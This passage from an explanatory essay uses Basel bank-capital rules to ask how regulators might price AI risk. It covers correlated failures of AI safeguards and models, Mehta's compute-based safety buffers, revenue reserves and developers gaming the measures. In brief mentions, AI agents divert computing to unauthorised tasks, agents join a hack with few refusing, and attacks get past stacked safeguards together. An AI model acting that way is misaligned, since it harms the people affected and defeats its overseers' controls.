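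Whatever categories it chose, the bank had to estimate the total operational loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000, known as its value at risk at the 99.9% level. The Committee let banks choose the method, and many used the loss distribution approach, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) describes.

For each cell, the bank estimated how many losses happen in a year and how large each one is. Most banks used a Poisson distribution for the number of losses, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate. They needed a fat-tailed distribution for the size, in which a few losses are vastly larger than the rest.

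A computer then simulates many possible years. Suppose a bank suffers an average of four external frauds a year in retail banking. In one simulated year, the computer might draw three frauds of €30,000, €80,000 and €2 million, for a total of €2.11 million. In another, it might draw six small frauds that total €400,000. After a million simulated years, the 99.9% loss for this cell is the amount that only 1,000 of the yearly totals exceed. The bank does the same for every other cell and then combines the results.

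A 1-in-1,000-year loss is hard to estimate from real records, and the Basel Committee required only five years of them. For its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses. The 20 largest made up almost 30% of the total amount, so a bank's estimate could depend heavily on whether it had suffered one of them. The median bank had no recorded loss of €10 million or more. Banks therefore had to consider losses at other banks and ask experts to imagine severe events. Among banks that submitted such scenarios, the median bank had about 15 imagined losses above €10 million for every real one.

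### Adding up the cells

Once a bank has a 99.9% loss for each cell, the simplest way to get a total is to add them up, and the Basel Committee made this the default. A bank could instead use its own estimates of how losses in different cells move together, but only if it convinced its supervisor that the estimates were sound. It also had to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates, particularly in periods of stress.

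Many bankers thought simple addition was too strict because it assumes that all the severe losses happen in the same year. Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon (2004) pointed out in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk* that two independent cells would both have their 1-in-1,000-year loss in the same year only once in a million years.

This makes addition look stricter than it is, because losses in one cell can exceed the combined requirement. Suppose each of two cells has a 99.9% loss of €100 million, so the bank holds €200 million. If each cell also has a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of losing more than €200 million, the bank's annual chance of losing more than it holds is at least about 1 in 2,000. The bank is still safer than the rules required, but its risk is far higher than one in a million.

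Adding the cells' figures can also understate the combined risk. Suppose each of two independent cells has a 0.09% chance per year of losing €1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. The 99.9% loss for each cell is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 0.1%. But the chance that at least one cell loses €1 billion is about 0.18%, so the combined 99.9% loss is €1 billion. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006) acknowledged that the combined figure could exceed the sum, though it considered this unlikely in practice.

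Frachot and his co-authors also complained that addition discouraged careful measurement. A bank that split its losses into more categories would usually get a larger sum and have to hold more capital for the same business.

### Losses with a common trigger

The loss distribution approach assumes that losses within a cell are independent, which is false when one mistake causes many losses. Suppose faulty software overcharges a bank's customers, and the bank pays 200 settlements of €1 million each in the same year. If the bank enters these as separate losses in five years of data, its model will predict an average of about 40 such settlements a year and assign almost no probability to another year with 200.

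In the 2014 guidance, the Federal Reserve said that banks could generally combine losses with a common trigger or a clear relationship to each other into a single event, even if the losses were spread over several years or business lines. In the example, the bank would enter one loss of €200 million, and its model would then allow for a single mistake costing that much. A bank that kept related losses separate had to model the connection between them explicitly.

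An AI regulator could use this rule too. If criminals steal one AI model and use it for ransomware, fraud and a biological attack, the regulator could record a single event with three effects. It could group the harms by cause without a common unit, but it would need one to measure the size of the whole event.

### How much credit banks claimed

In the 2008 survey, the Basel Committee compared the capital that banks calculated with the simple sum of the capital for each category. The median bank's figure was 22.4% lower, so a bank whose categories added up to €1 billion would have held €776 million. This reduction, or diversification credit, ranged from zero to 48% across the middle half of banks. The median was 39% in Europe and 43% in North America, while the Japanese banks in the comparison took no reduction.

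The survey also suggests that banks thought losses in different categories were only weakly related. The median bank's capital was only 8.3% higher than it would have been if the bank had treated them as fully independent.

Frachot and colleagues argued for even larger reductions. Using data from the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, they found that the correlation between the yearly losses in two cells was typically below 5%. In their model, it stayed below 4% even if the numbers of losses in the two cells rose and fell exactly together. A cell's yearly total depends mostly on whether it has a huge loss, so a few extra ordinary losses make little difference.

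Researchers at Crédit Agricole proposed that banks use a correlation between cells of no more than 5% to 10%. If all 56 cells were the same size, their formula at 5% would cut the capital above the expected loss by about 74%. Real cells differ greatly in size, which would make the reduction smaller. The formula also assumes that the sizes of losses in different cells are unrelated. This could easily be false if weak management let both frauds and accounting errors grow large before anyone noticed. Large banks like Crédit Agricole stood to hold less capital if supervisors accepted low correlations.

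Banks had little evidence for the correlations they chose between losses. In 2006, the Basel Committee reported that most had yet to develop a defensible method for choosing them. Two years later, 17 of the 42 banks it surveyed relied at least partly on expert judgement, 15 used their own loss data, and 12 did not model connections between losses. The Committee also warned that the most popular technique might underestimate the chance of several extreme losses happening together.

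### Why the Committee removed the models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed to end the use of banks' internal models for operational risk (*Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, 2016). It argued that the models were too complex, and that banks built them in such different ways that supervisors could not compare the results. It said this had made capital requirements more variable and eroded confidence in the ratios that investors and supervisors use to judge whether a bank is safe. In its press release, the Basel Committee (2016) said it wanted to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk.

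The models were also fragile, according to *Bank capital for operational risk*, because the data were poor and small changes in the data could dramatically change the result. A bank that added one large lawsuit to its records could need far more capital, even if its business had become no riskier.

It was also hard to tell whether a low figure meant low risk. In the 2008 survey, the median bank with an internal model held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 12.8% for other banks. Yet the banks with models had more large losses, even after the Basel Committee adjusted for their size. They may have had better controls or better records, but they also had an obvious reason to prefer models that produced low figures.

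These problems are discouraging for anyone hoping to model AI risk the same way. Although banks had millions of recorded losses measured in a single unit, supervisors still could not trust the 99.9% figures. Even with an agreed dollar value for every harm, an AI regulator would have to estimate rare catastrophes from almost no data and guess how they were connected.

### The replacement formula

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2023) sets out the formula that replaced the models. It starts with the business indicator, which measures the size of a bank's business using three-year averages of items from its financial statements, such as interest and income from services. The Committee uses the indicator as a rough proxy for operational risk because that risk tends to grow with the size of the business.

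The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part from €1 billion to €30 billion by 15%, and anything above €30 billion by 18%. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion, the first billion adds €120 million and the other four add €600 million, which gives a business indicator component (BIC) of €720 million.

The bank then adjusts this amount for its own history, using the loss component (LC) of 15 times its average yearly loss. The capital requirement is

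$$\text{Capital} = \text{BIC} \times \ln\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{\text{LC}}{\text{BIC}}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. Everything after the multiplication sign is the loss multiplier. It equals 1 when the loss component and the business indicator component are the same. The table shows what the bank with an indicator of €5 billion would have to hold at different levels of past losses.

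| Average yearly loss | Loss component | Loss multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €390 million |
| €24 million | €360 million | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | €720 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | €1.44 billion | 1.24 | €894 million |

Doubling the average loss from €48 million to €96 million raises the requirement by only 24%. A bank that had never recorded an operational loss would still have to hold €390 million, because ten years without a loss don't prove that it is safe.

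National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank in their country. Our bank would then hold €720 million whatever its loss record, and a careless bank would need no more capital than a careful one of the same size.

The formula needs no correlations because it uses average losses. If fraud costs a bank €30 million in an average year and lawsuits cost it €66 million, the average total is €96 million, whether or not the two tend to happen in the same year. The total 99.9% loss does depend on this. An AI regulator could also avoid correlations by basing its requirements on average harm. It would still need a common unit to add up the averages, and the result would not show how bad the worst years could be.

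Basel standards bind banks only where national regulators adopt them. In the United States, regulators were still at the proposal stage in March 2026.

### Harm that the bank doesn't pay for

Losses in the 56 cells share a unit only because banks count their own costs. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, these costs include settlements, legal fees, repairs and money set aside for likely payments. A bank has to convert only between currencies, and it uses the exchange rates from its own financial statements.

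The Committee's list puts "human losses" from terrorism and vandalism under damage to physical assets. Some deaths may not affect the loss component at all. Suppose a customer dies in an accident at a branch, the bank pays the family €300,000 and its insurer repays €290,000. The bank's net loss is €10,000, which is below the €20,000 minimum for including an event.

This is a reasonable way to treat the accident if the aim is to make sure the bank can survive its losses. The bank's capital has to cover the €10,000 that remains after insurance, and the insurer has its own capital to cover the rest. Other laws deal with the safety of the branch.

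AI rules, by contrast, are mostly meant to protect people outside the company. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the developer may pay nothing unless a court finds it liable. A developer worth $5 billion also can't lose more than that, whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion.

Lawmakers could try to close this gap by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause. Courts would convert deaths, injuries and breaches of privacy into money, and a regulator could add up the payments it expected each developer to make. This might work fairly well for common harms with identifiable victims, but it would work badly for damage to democracy, where few people could prove a personal loss, and for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. The regulator would also adopt the courts' valuations of different harms, and in many countries the compensation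 for a death depends partly on how much the victim earned.

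## When do several AI risks deserve credit for diversification?

Many banks with internal models claimed a diversification credit, and an AI developer could ask for one too. Suppose a regulator requires $100 million for the risk that a model helps hackers and another $100 million for the risk that it helps fraudsters. If the worst years for hacking and fraud rarely coincide, a total of $200 million looks too high.

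### The square-root formula

The standard calculation starts from the variance of a loss, which is the average squared distance between the loss and its mean. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. For two losses A and B,

$$\text{Var}(A+B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the losses. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they are independent.

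Now suppose the regulator sets every requirement *K* at the same multiple of the standard deviation, such as 3σ. Multiplying the equation by nine and taking the square root gives

$$K_{A+B} = \sqrt{K_A^2 + K_B^2 + 2\rho K_A K_B}$$

| Correlation | Combined requirement | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $141 million | 29% |
| 0.5 | $173 million | 13% |
| 1 | $200 million | None |

The diversification credit grows with the number of risks. Ten uncorrelated risks that need $100 million each would together need $316 million instead of $1 billion. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would need $742 million.

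The formula is exact only if the same multiple of the standard deviation works for each risk and for their total. It does for losses that follow a bell curve, but may not for a dangerous AI model, which might do little damage in 99 years out of 100 and a catastrophic amount in the other. The formula also assumes that the developer covers its average losses separately, that the variance is finite, and that ρ describes very bad years as well as ordinary ones. The last assumption could fail at a bank, where card fraud and typing errors may be unrelated in a normal year, but one botched computer upgrade could cause huge losses of both kinds.

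### Why the credit has no size when units differ

A correlation has no unit, because it is the covariance divided by both standard deviations and the units cancel. A forecaster can therefore say that yearly cyber damage in dollars and yearly deaths from biological misuse have a correlation of 0.2, without deciding how many dollars a death counts for. Calculating the variance of their sum requires that conversion rate, because deaths and dollars can't be added without it.

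If a developer must be ready for $1 billion of cyber damage and 200 deaths, and the two risks are uncorrelated, the diversification credit from the square-root formula depends on the rate used to convert deaths into dollars.

| Dollars per death | Simple sum | Combined requirement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.2 billion | $1.02 billion | 15% |
| $5 million | $2 billion | $1.41 billion | 29% |
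| $20 million | $5 billion | $4.12 billion | 18% |
| $100 million | $21 billion | $20.02 billion | 5% |

The percentage credit is largest when the two risks are the same size, so a higher value for a death can raise or lower it. Whatever that value is, the credit for two uncorrelated risks never exceeds 29%. But even if a regulator knew the exact percentage, it would still need a value for a death to calculate the credit in dollars. At $5 million per death the developer saves 29%, or about $590 million, while at $20 million it saves only 18%, or about $880 million.

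### When the whole needs more than its parts

Even when every harm is measured in dollars, combining risks can call for a surcharge instead of a credit. A risk measure is subadditive if the amount required for combined risks never exceeds the sum of the amounts required separately. Value at risk is not subadditive, as shown by the two categories of bank loss that required nothing separately but €1 billion together. Or suppose two independent bonds each have a 0.9% chance per year of defaulting and costing their owner $1 million. At the 99% level, each has a value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of $1 million. The square-root formula would require nothing for the pair, because both of its inputs are zero.

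Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, is $900,000 for each of the same two bonds and about $1.01 million for the pair, which gives a diversification credit of 44%. Many AI catastrophes would resemble these bonds in having a small yearly probability and an enormous loss, so a regulator's choice of measure could determine whether a developer gets any credit.

Expected shortfall also has a shortcoming, because it's infinite for losses with an infinite average. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) study such losses in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. In a simple case, the loss is at least $1 million and exceeds $*x* million with probability 1/*x*. It exceeds $10 million 10% of the time, $100 million 1% of the time and $1 billion 0.1% of the time. Each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite.

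Suppose two developers face independent losses of this kind, and each has a reserve of $10 million. Alone, each has a 10% chance of running out. If they split every loss equally, that chance rises to about 11.5%. Each developer then pays only half of its own loss but also half of the other's, and half of a very large loss still exceeds its reserve. A supervisor who wanted the pair to cover their combined losses 90% of the time would have to require about $22.7 million in total, more than the $20 million sum of their separate requirements. Chen and colleagues prove that pooling such losses raises the chance of running out at every reserve above the minimum loss.

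Real losses have an upper limit because the world's wealth is finite, but this makes little difference to the example. If no loss could exceed $100 trillion, the pooled developers would still run out of reserves 11.5% of the time, because a $100 trillion loss exhausts a $10 million reserve just as a larger one would. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also finds that the penalty for pooling can carry over to some losses with an upper limit. A limit does make expected shortfall finite again, and pooling never does harm by that measure.

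*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) raises the subtler objection that these pooling results change what "riskier" means. Economists usually call a loss riskier if it strays further from its average, but that test can't be used when the average is infinite. The pooling results instead compare the chances of exceeding any given amount. That seems the right comparison for a regulator who worries about a reserve running out, but it would be incomplete for one who also cares how large the shortfall is.

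Researchers have used infinite-mean models for nuclear accidents and for banks' operational losses, according to Chen and colleagues. The record of AI harm is too short to show whether the harm is as heavy-tailed.

### Common-mode failure

Losses can also coincide because of a common-mode failure, in which one cause triggers several supposedly separate risks or disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. For example, a flood can disable both a nuclear plant's main pump and its backup.

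Nuclear safety analysts often describe this with the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into those that occur alone and those shared by the whole group. Beta is the shared fraction. The model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026).

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against misuse: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its answers and a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. Each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million attempts. If beta is 10%, a common cause disables all three 0.1% of the time, and each fails for reasons of its own the other 0.9%. The chance of joint failure is then about

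$$0.001 + 0.009^3 \approx 0.001$$

The chance that all three safeguards fail together is one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. Nearly all of that chance comes from the common cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether techniques for making AI safe fail independently, gives an example in which independent layers reduce the chance of failure from 1% to one in ten billion. If 10% of each layer's failures came from a cause shared by all the layers, no number of layers could reduce that chance below one in a thousand.

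A 10% share is high for some equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that, in US nuclear plants, about 1% of the failures to start in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both. The share is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as fire or debris. But even a 1% share would make the three AI safeguards about a hundred times more likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

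The share is also hard to estimate. The plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues expect the lack of failures to make estimates increasingly difficult. AI regulators would start with much less data than the plants have.

A common cause can eliminate a diversification credit even when the correlation between two risks is low. Suppose each of two AI risks has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss and otherwise causes none, and the regulator wants the developer to be able to cover its losses in all but the worst 0.1% of years. If the risks are independent, both losses happen in only 0.01% of years, so $100 million is enough for the pair. If a common cause accounts for 10% of each risk, both happen in about 0.108% of years, and the developer needs the full $200 million. The correlation is still only about 0.1, so the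 square-root formula would require just $148 million.

### Do AI systems fail together?

Two AI systems can share training data, a base model, a supplier or software tools. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists these shared elements and the weaknesses that can come with them. For example, models trained on the same public data may pick up the same planted errors, and an input that fools one model may fool another built on the same base model. Buying from different companies helps only partly, because their models are usually trained on overlapping data. An attack that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere. This is one reason *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safety buffers that respond to risk across the sector.

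Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to agree, even when they shared neither, which suggests that the problem will persist as models improve.

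Copies of one model are particularly poor backups for each other. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of AI agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Using a model from a different company made no further difference.

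In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that the errors of copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, and those of models from different families 0.40. By the variance arithmetic behind the square-root formula, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families about 2.2. The tests used small models and questions about popular misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlations.

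*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation between the errors of larger commercial models. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

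Combining several versions of a program can reduce failures even when the versions tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. The researchers had AI agents write 48 versions and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But when three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

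Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures. But if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall when they tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement that independence would have brought, and less than 30% when one model had written them all.

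Developers can try to choose models that fail differently, but the available models may be too similar. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers and picked groups of five whose answers differed most in structure. With majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to how little the models differed. They also point to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took part in unauthorised activity and few refused.

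Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline researchers choose for independent models and on which models and questions they sample. The 33% baseline, for instance, assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting. If one is a common misconception, even unrelated models would agree more often.

A bigger gap is that the experiments mostly measure wrong answers and faulty programs. They are strong evidence against multiplying the failure rates of several AI safeguards, especially when one model checks another, but much weaker evidence on whether a bad year for cyberattacks is also likely to be a bad year for biological misuse.

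### Some credit or none?

The case for some credit is that AI risks are surely not perfectly correlated, so simply adding them up could make requirements needlessly expensive and delay useful systems. A simple sum also gives a developer no reward for making its risks more separate, for example by putting an independent safeguard in front of its model's biology knowledge. The voting experiments show that even imperfect independence can prevent many failures.

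However, a regulator would usually have to guess the correlation between risks. If it gives too much credit, other people bear harm that the developer should have prevented, whereas too little credit makes the developer spend more than it needs to. Developers would also have a financial reason to argue for low correlations, as banks did.

Testing can provide limited evidence that safeguards rarely fail together. To show with 95% confidence that three safeguards fail together less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure. For once in a million, it would need about three million. The tests would also have to resemble real attacks, in which attackers look for a weakness that all three safeguards share.

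The best approach is probably to give no credit by default and let developers earn it. The Basel Committee did much the same when it let banks use their own correlation estimates only if supervisors found them sound. An AI developer could be required to show that two risks don't depend on the same model, safeguards or security system, and that its safeguards rarely failed together in tests. Having different suppliers wouldn't by itself count as evidence that the risks are separate. Developers could also pair AI safeguards with conventional software. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that protection systems can be less likely to fail from a common cause if they use different technologies.

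A diversification credit would make sense within a single domain, where harms are measured in the same unit. Across domains, a regulator could set a separate requirement for each and give no credit, which avoids having to convert one kind of harm into another. That could be stricter than necessary, but nobody could calculate by how much without first assigning a dollar value to a death.

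## Can a charge be proportional to AI risk?

Bank capital absorbs losses and also makes risky lending more expensive. A bank must fund a larger share of a riskier loan with shareholders' money, and shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors because they lose money first.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes how a bank's capital requirement depends on its risk. The bank multiplies each exposure, such as the amount of a loan, by a risk weight and adds the results to get its risk-weighted assets. A bank that has lent €100 million to companies at a weight of 100% and €100 million to home buyers at 30% has risk-weighted assets of €130 million. Basel's 6% minimum for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shares and retained profits, comes to €7.8 million. The company loans account for €6 million of that.

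A reserve could make risk expensive for an AI developer even where the money couldn't compensate for the loss, such as when people die. Having to set aside a billion dollars might make the developer reconsider a dangerous release. But if a biological risk is ten times as harmful as a cyber risk and brings the same charge, the developer has no financial reason to work harder to reduce the biological one. A proportional charge therefore needs a ratio scale, and a common unit if it covers several harm domains.

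### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta adapts the Basel rules to AI models that developers use internally, for example to do research or write software. In place of risk-weighted assets he proposes Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), an estimate of how far the damage could spread if a model turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer didn't intend:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

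*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the industry's most widely deployed model. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a small minimum for *R* once a model is capable enough.

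Two other measures adjust the result. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to testers who are independent of the developer and have fuller access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers pressure it.

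A model with a high ECAR, little testing or a low robustness score needs a larger buffer. A bank's buffer is money, but Mehta's consists of extra safety work and restrictions on how the developer uses the model. The requirements would be stricter for the most important developers, and would tighten for everyone when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry.

Mehta describes an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. He gives it 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵ "weighted FLOP". But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The buffer is based on these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the example's top-tier threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.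 The central estimate would have put the agent one tier lower, so the developer faces a stricter buffer requirement because it didn't disclose more.

The agent's testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but most of them work for the developer.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
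| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75, but the agent has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The developer must therefore restrict its network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative.

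### Does twice the score mean twice the harm?

Weighted FLOP measures computing on a ratio scale, so one model can take twice as much computing to train as another without being twice as harmful. A lorry's weight is also on a ratio scale, but a 40-tonne lorry needn't be twice as dangerous as a 20-tonne one. Doubling the computing used in training might make a model slightly better at everything it already did, or it might make the model able to plan an attack on a power grid.

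The autonomy and reach figures are a bigger problem, because they rest partly on judgement. Assessors might agree that one system is more autonomous than another but have no reason to score it 0.70 rather than 0.49. Measuring autonomy from 0 to 10 would raise every score tenfold and leave the comparisons unchanged. Squaring every autonomy figure, however, stretches the scale unevenly. It keeps the systems in the same order of autonomy, with 0 and 1 still at the ends, but it can reverse the order of their ECARs. Suppose the developer also has an office assistant that took as long to train as the research agent but has less autonomy and more reach.

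| System | Autonomy | Reach | ECAR | ECAR with autonomy squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Office assistant | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.72 × 10²⁵ |

The assistant's ECAR is 14% higher than the agent's under the first numbering and about a third as large under the second. A charge proportional to ECAR would therefore depend heavily on the choice of numbering, even though both fit the assessors' judgements equally well. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring autonomy directly, for example by the length of task a system can finish unaided, but it would still have to show that harm rises in proportion to task length.

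Both factors also change when the industry does. If another company builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous record holder, the research agent's autonomy figure halves. Its cautious ECAR falls from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it drops out of the top tier even though it is no safer. If every system became twice as autonomous at once, no autonomy figure would change. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and his separate index of industry-wide progress, which includes tests of dangerous capabilities and autonomous work, would probably reflect such a jump. A simpler solution would be to tie the scale to the most autonomous system of a particular year, much as price indices use a base year.

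ECAR also covers only some kinds of harm. A model with no autonomy scores zero, however much its answers would help someone make a pathogen. That is reasonable for an index of what a misaligned model could do by itself, but a regulator couldn't use ECAR to charge for the risk of misuse.

Mehta anticipates much of this criticism. He points out that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, that markets don't continuously reprice a laboratory's risk, and that no central bank could step in after a failure. He also says his ratios and tiers might create false assurance. He replies that he borrows the function of the Basel rules, not their form. Risk-weighted assets are imperfect estimates too, but they are still useful because they require banks to make an estimate, document it and act on it. He wants pilot exercises to calibrate his measures and show where they are wrong.

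This is a good defence of having the measures, but the exercises he describes couldn't show that a charge was proportional. They would simulate events such as a theft of model files and record how quickly people responded and how long the intruder remained. They might show that systems with high scores are harder to contain. Testing whether twice the score means twice the harm would require measuring the harm, which again requires choosing a unit. The worked example doesn't need proportionality, though. An agent with ten times the ECAR would still be in the top tier, and nobody could say what twice as much network isolation would be. Mehta's system only needs scores good enough to put the more dangerous models in the stricter tiers, which is much easier.

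### A reserve based on revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposes a reserve of money equal to a share of the developer's revenue from tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for.

| Kind of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with strict limits on its outputs | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
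| General, with outside testing | Standard tests passed, with partial proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous | Nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

A developer in the highest tier with $10 billion of token revenue would set aside $2 billion to $3.5 billion or more. It would still own the money, so the cost is the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that is 10 percentage points a year, a reserve of $3.5 billion costs $350 million a year. Chatwell hopes investors would see the lower profits and press for safer models. He calls the figures illustrative and accepts that the non-financial risks matter more than the financial ones.

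Revenue is in dollars and accountants already check it, which gives this proposal an advantage over ECAR. But revenue is a poor measure of exposure. A bank that lends €100 million can lose at most €100 million on the loan, so it makes sense to apply a percentage to that amount. Token revenue doesn't cap the harm in this way, since a criminal might pay $20 for tokens that help him steal $50 million. If a developer doubled its prices and kept its customers, its reserve would double while the risk stayed the same. A model that anyone could download free would need no reserve, and neither would one that the developer kept for internal use.

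The percentages have the same weakness as Mehta's autonomy figures. Rates of 35% in the top tier and 1% in the bottom tier would be proportional to risk only if a dollar of revenue in the top tier brought 35 times as much expected harm as a dollar in the bottom tier, and nobody has evidence for that or any other ratio.

Even a perfect measure of harm wouldn't settle the size of the charge. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks their owners didn't authorise, which raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. All the harm is lost output, so it can be measured in a single unit. In an example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to one industry but worse off if it applies to the other. Suppose one industry makes software and the other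 makes devices. More AI in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then pays better in the software industry, so the agents there divert less, and total diversion can fall. A charge on AI in the device industry would prevent this. Pinter built the example to show that the reversal is possible, and it disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

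### Gaming and the output floor

A charge gives companies a reason to make their risk look small. Many banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and the Basel Committee acknowledged that this gives them an incentive to produce low weights. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reforms to the Basel III Capital Framework* (2018) notes that banks with similar businesses and risks arrived at significantly different weights. EU legislation on EU Monitor states that internal models tend to underestimate risk.

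The Basel Committee responded with the output floor. A bank that uses its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets must also calculate them by a standard method, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum Tier 1 capital from €3.6 billion to €4.35 billion. If its models had given €80 billion, the floor would have made no difference.

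Governments disagree about whether to adopt the floor. The UK plans to phase it in fully by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). US regulators left it out of the rules they proposed in March 2026. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposal. His *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) objects that, for trading risks, the proposal would turn the standard result from a floor into a cap. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*. On 1 December she told Congress that the Fed should finalise the rules that month, according to Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026).

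AI developers would have similar temptations. Under Chatwell's tiers, a company with $10 billion of token revenue would save at least $1 billion in reserves by persuading the regulator that its model belonged in the middle tier instead of the top one. Mehta expects laboratories to game his measures and proposes three defences modelled on banking:

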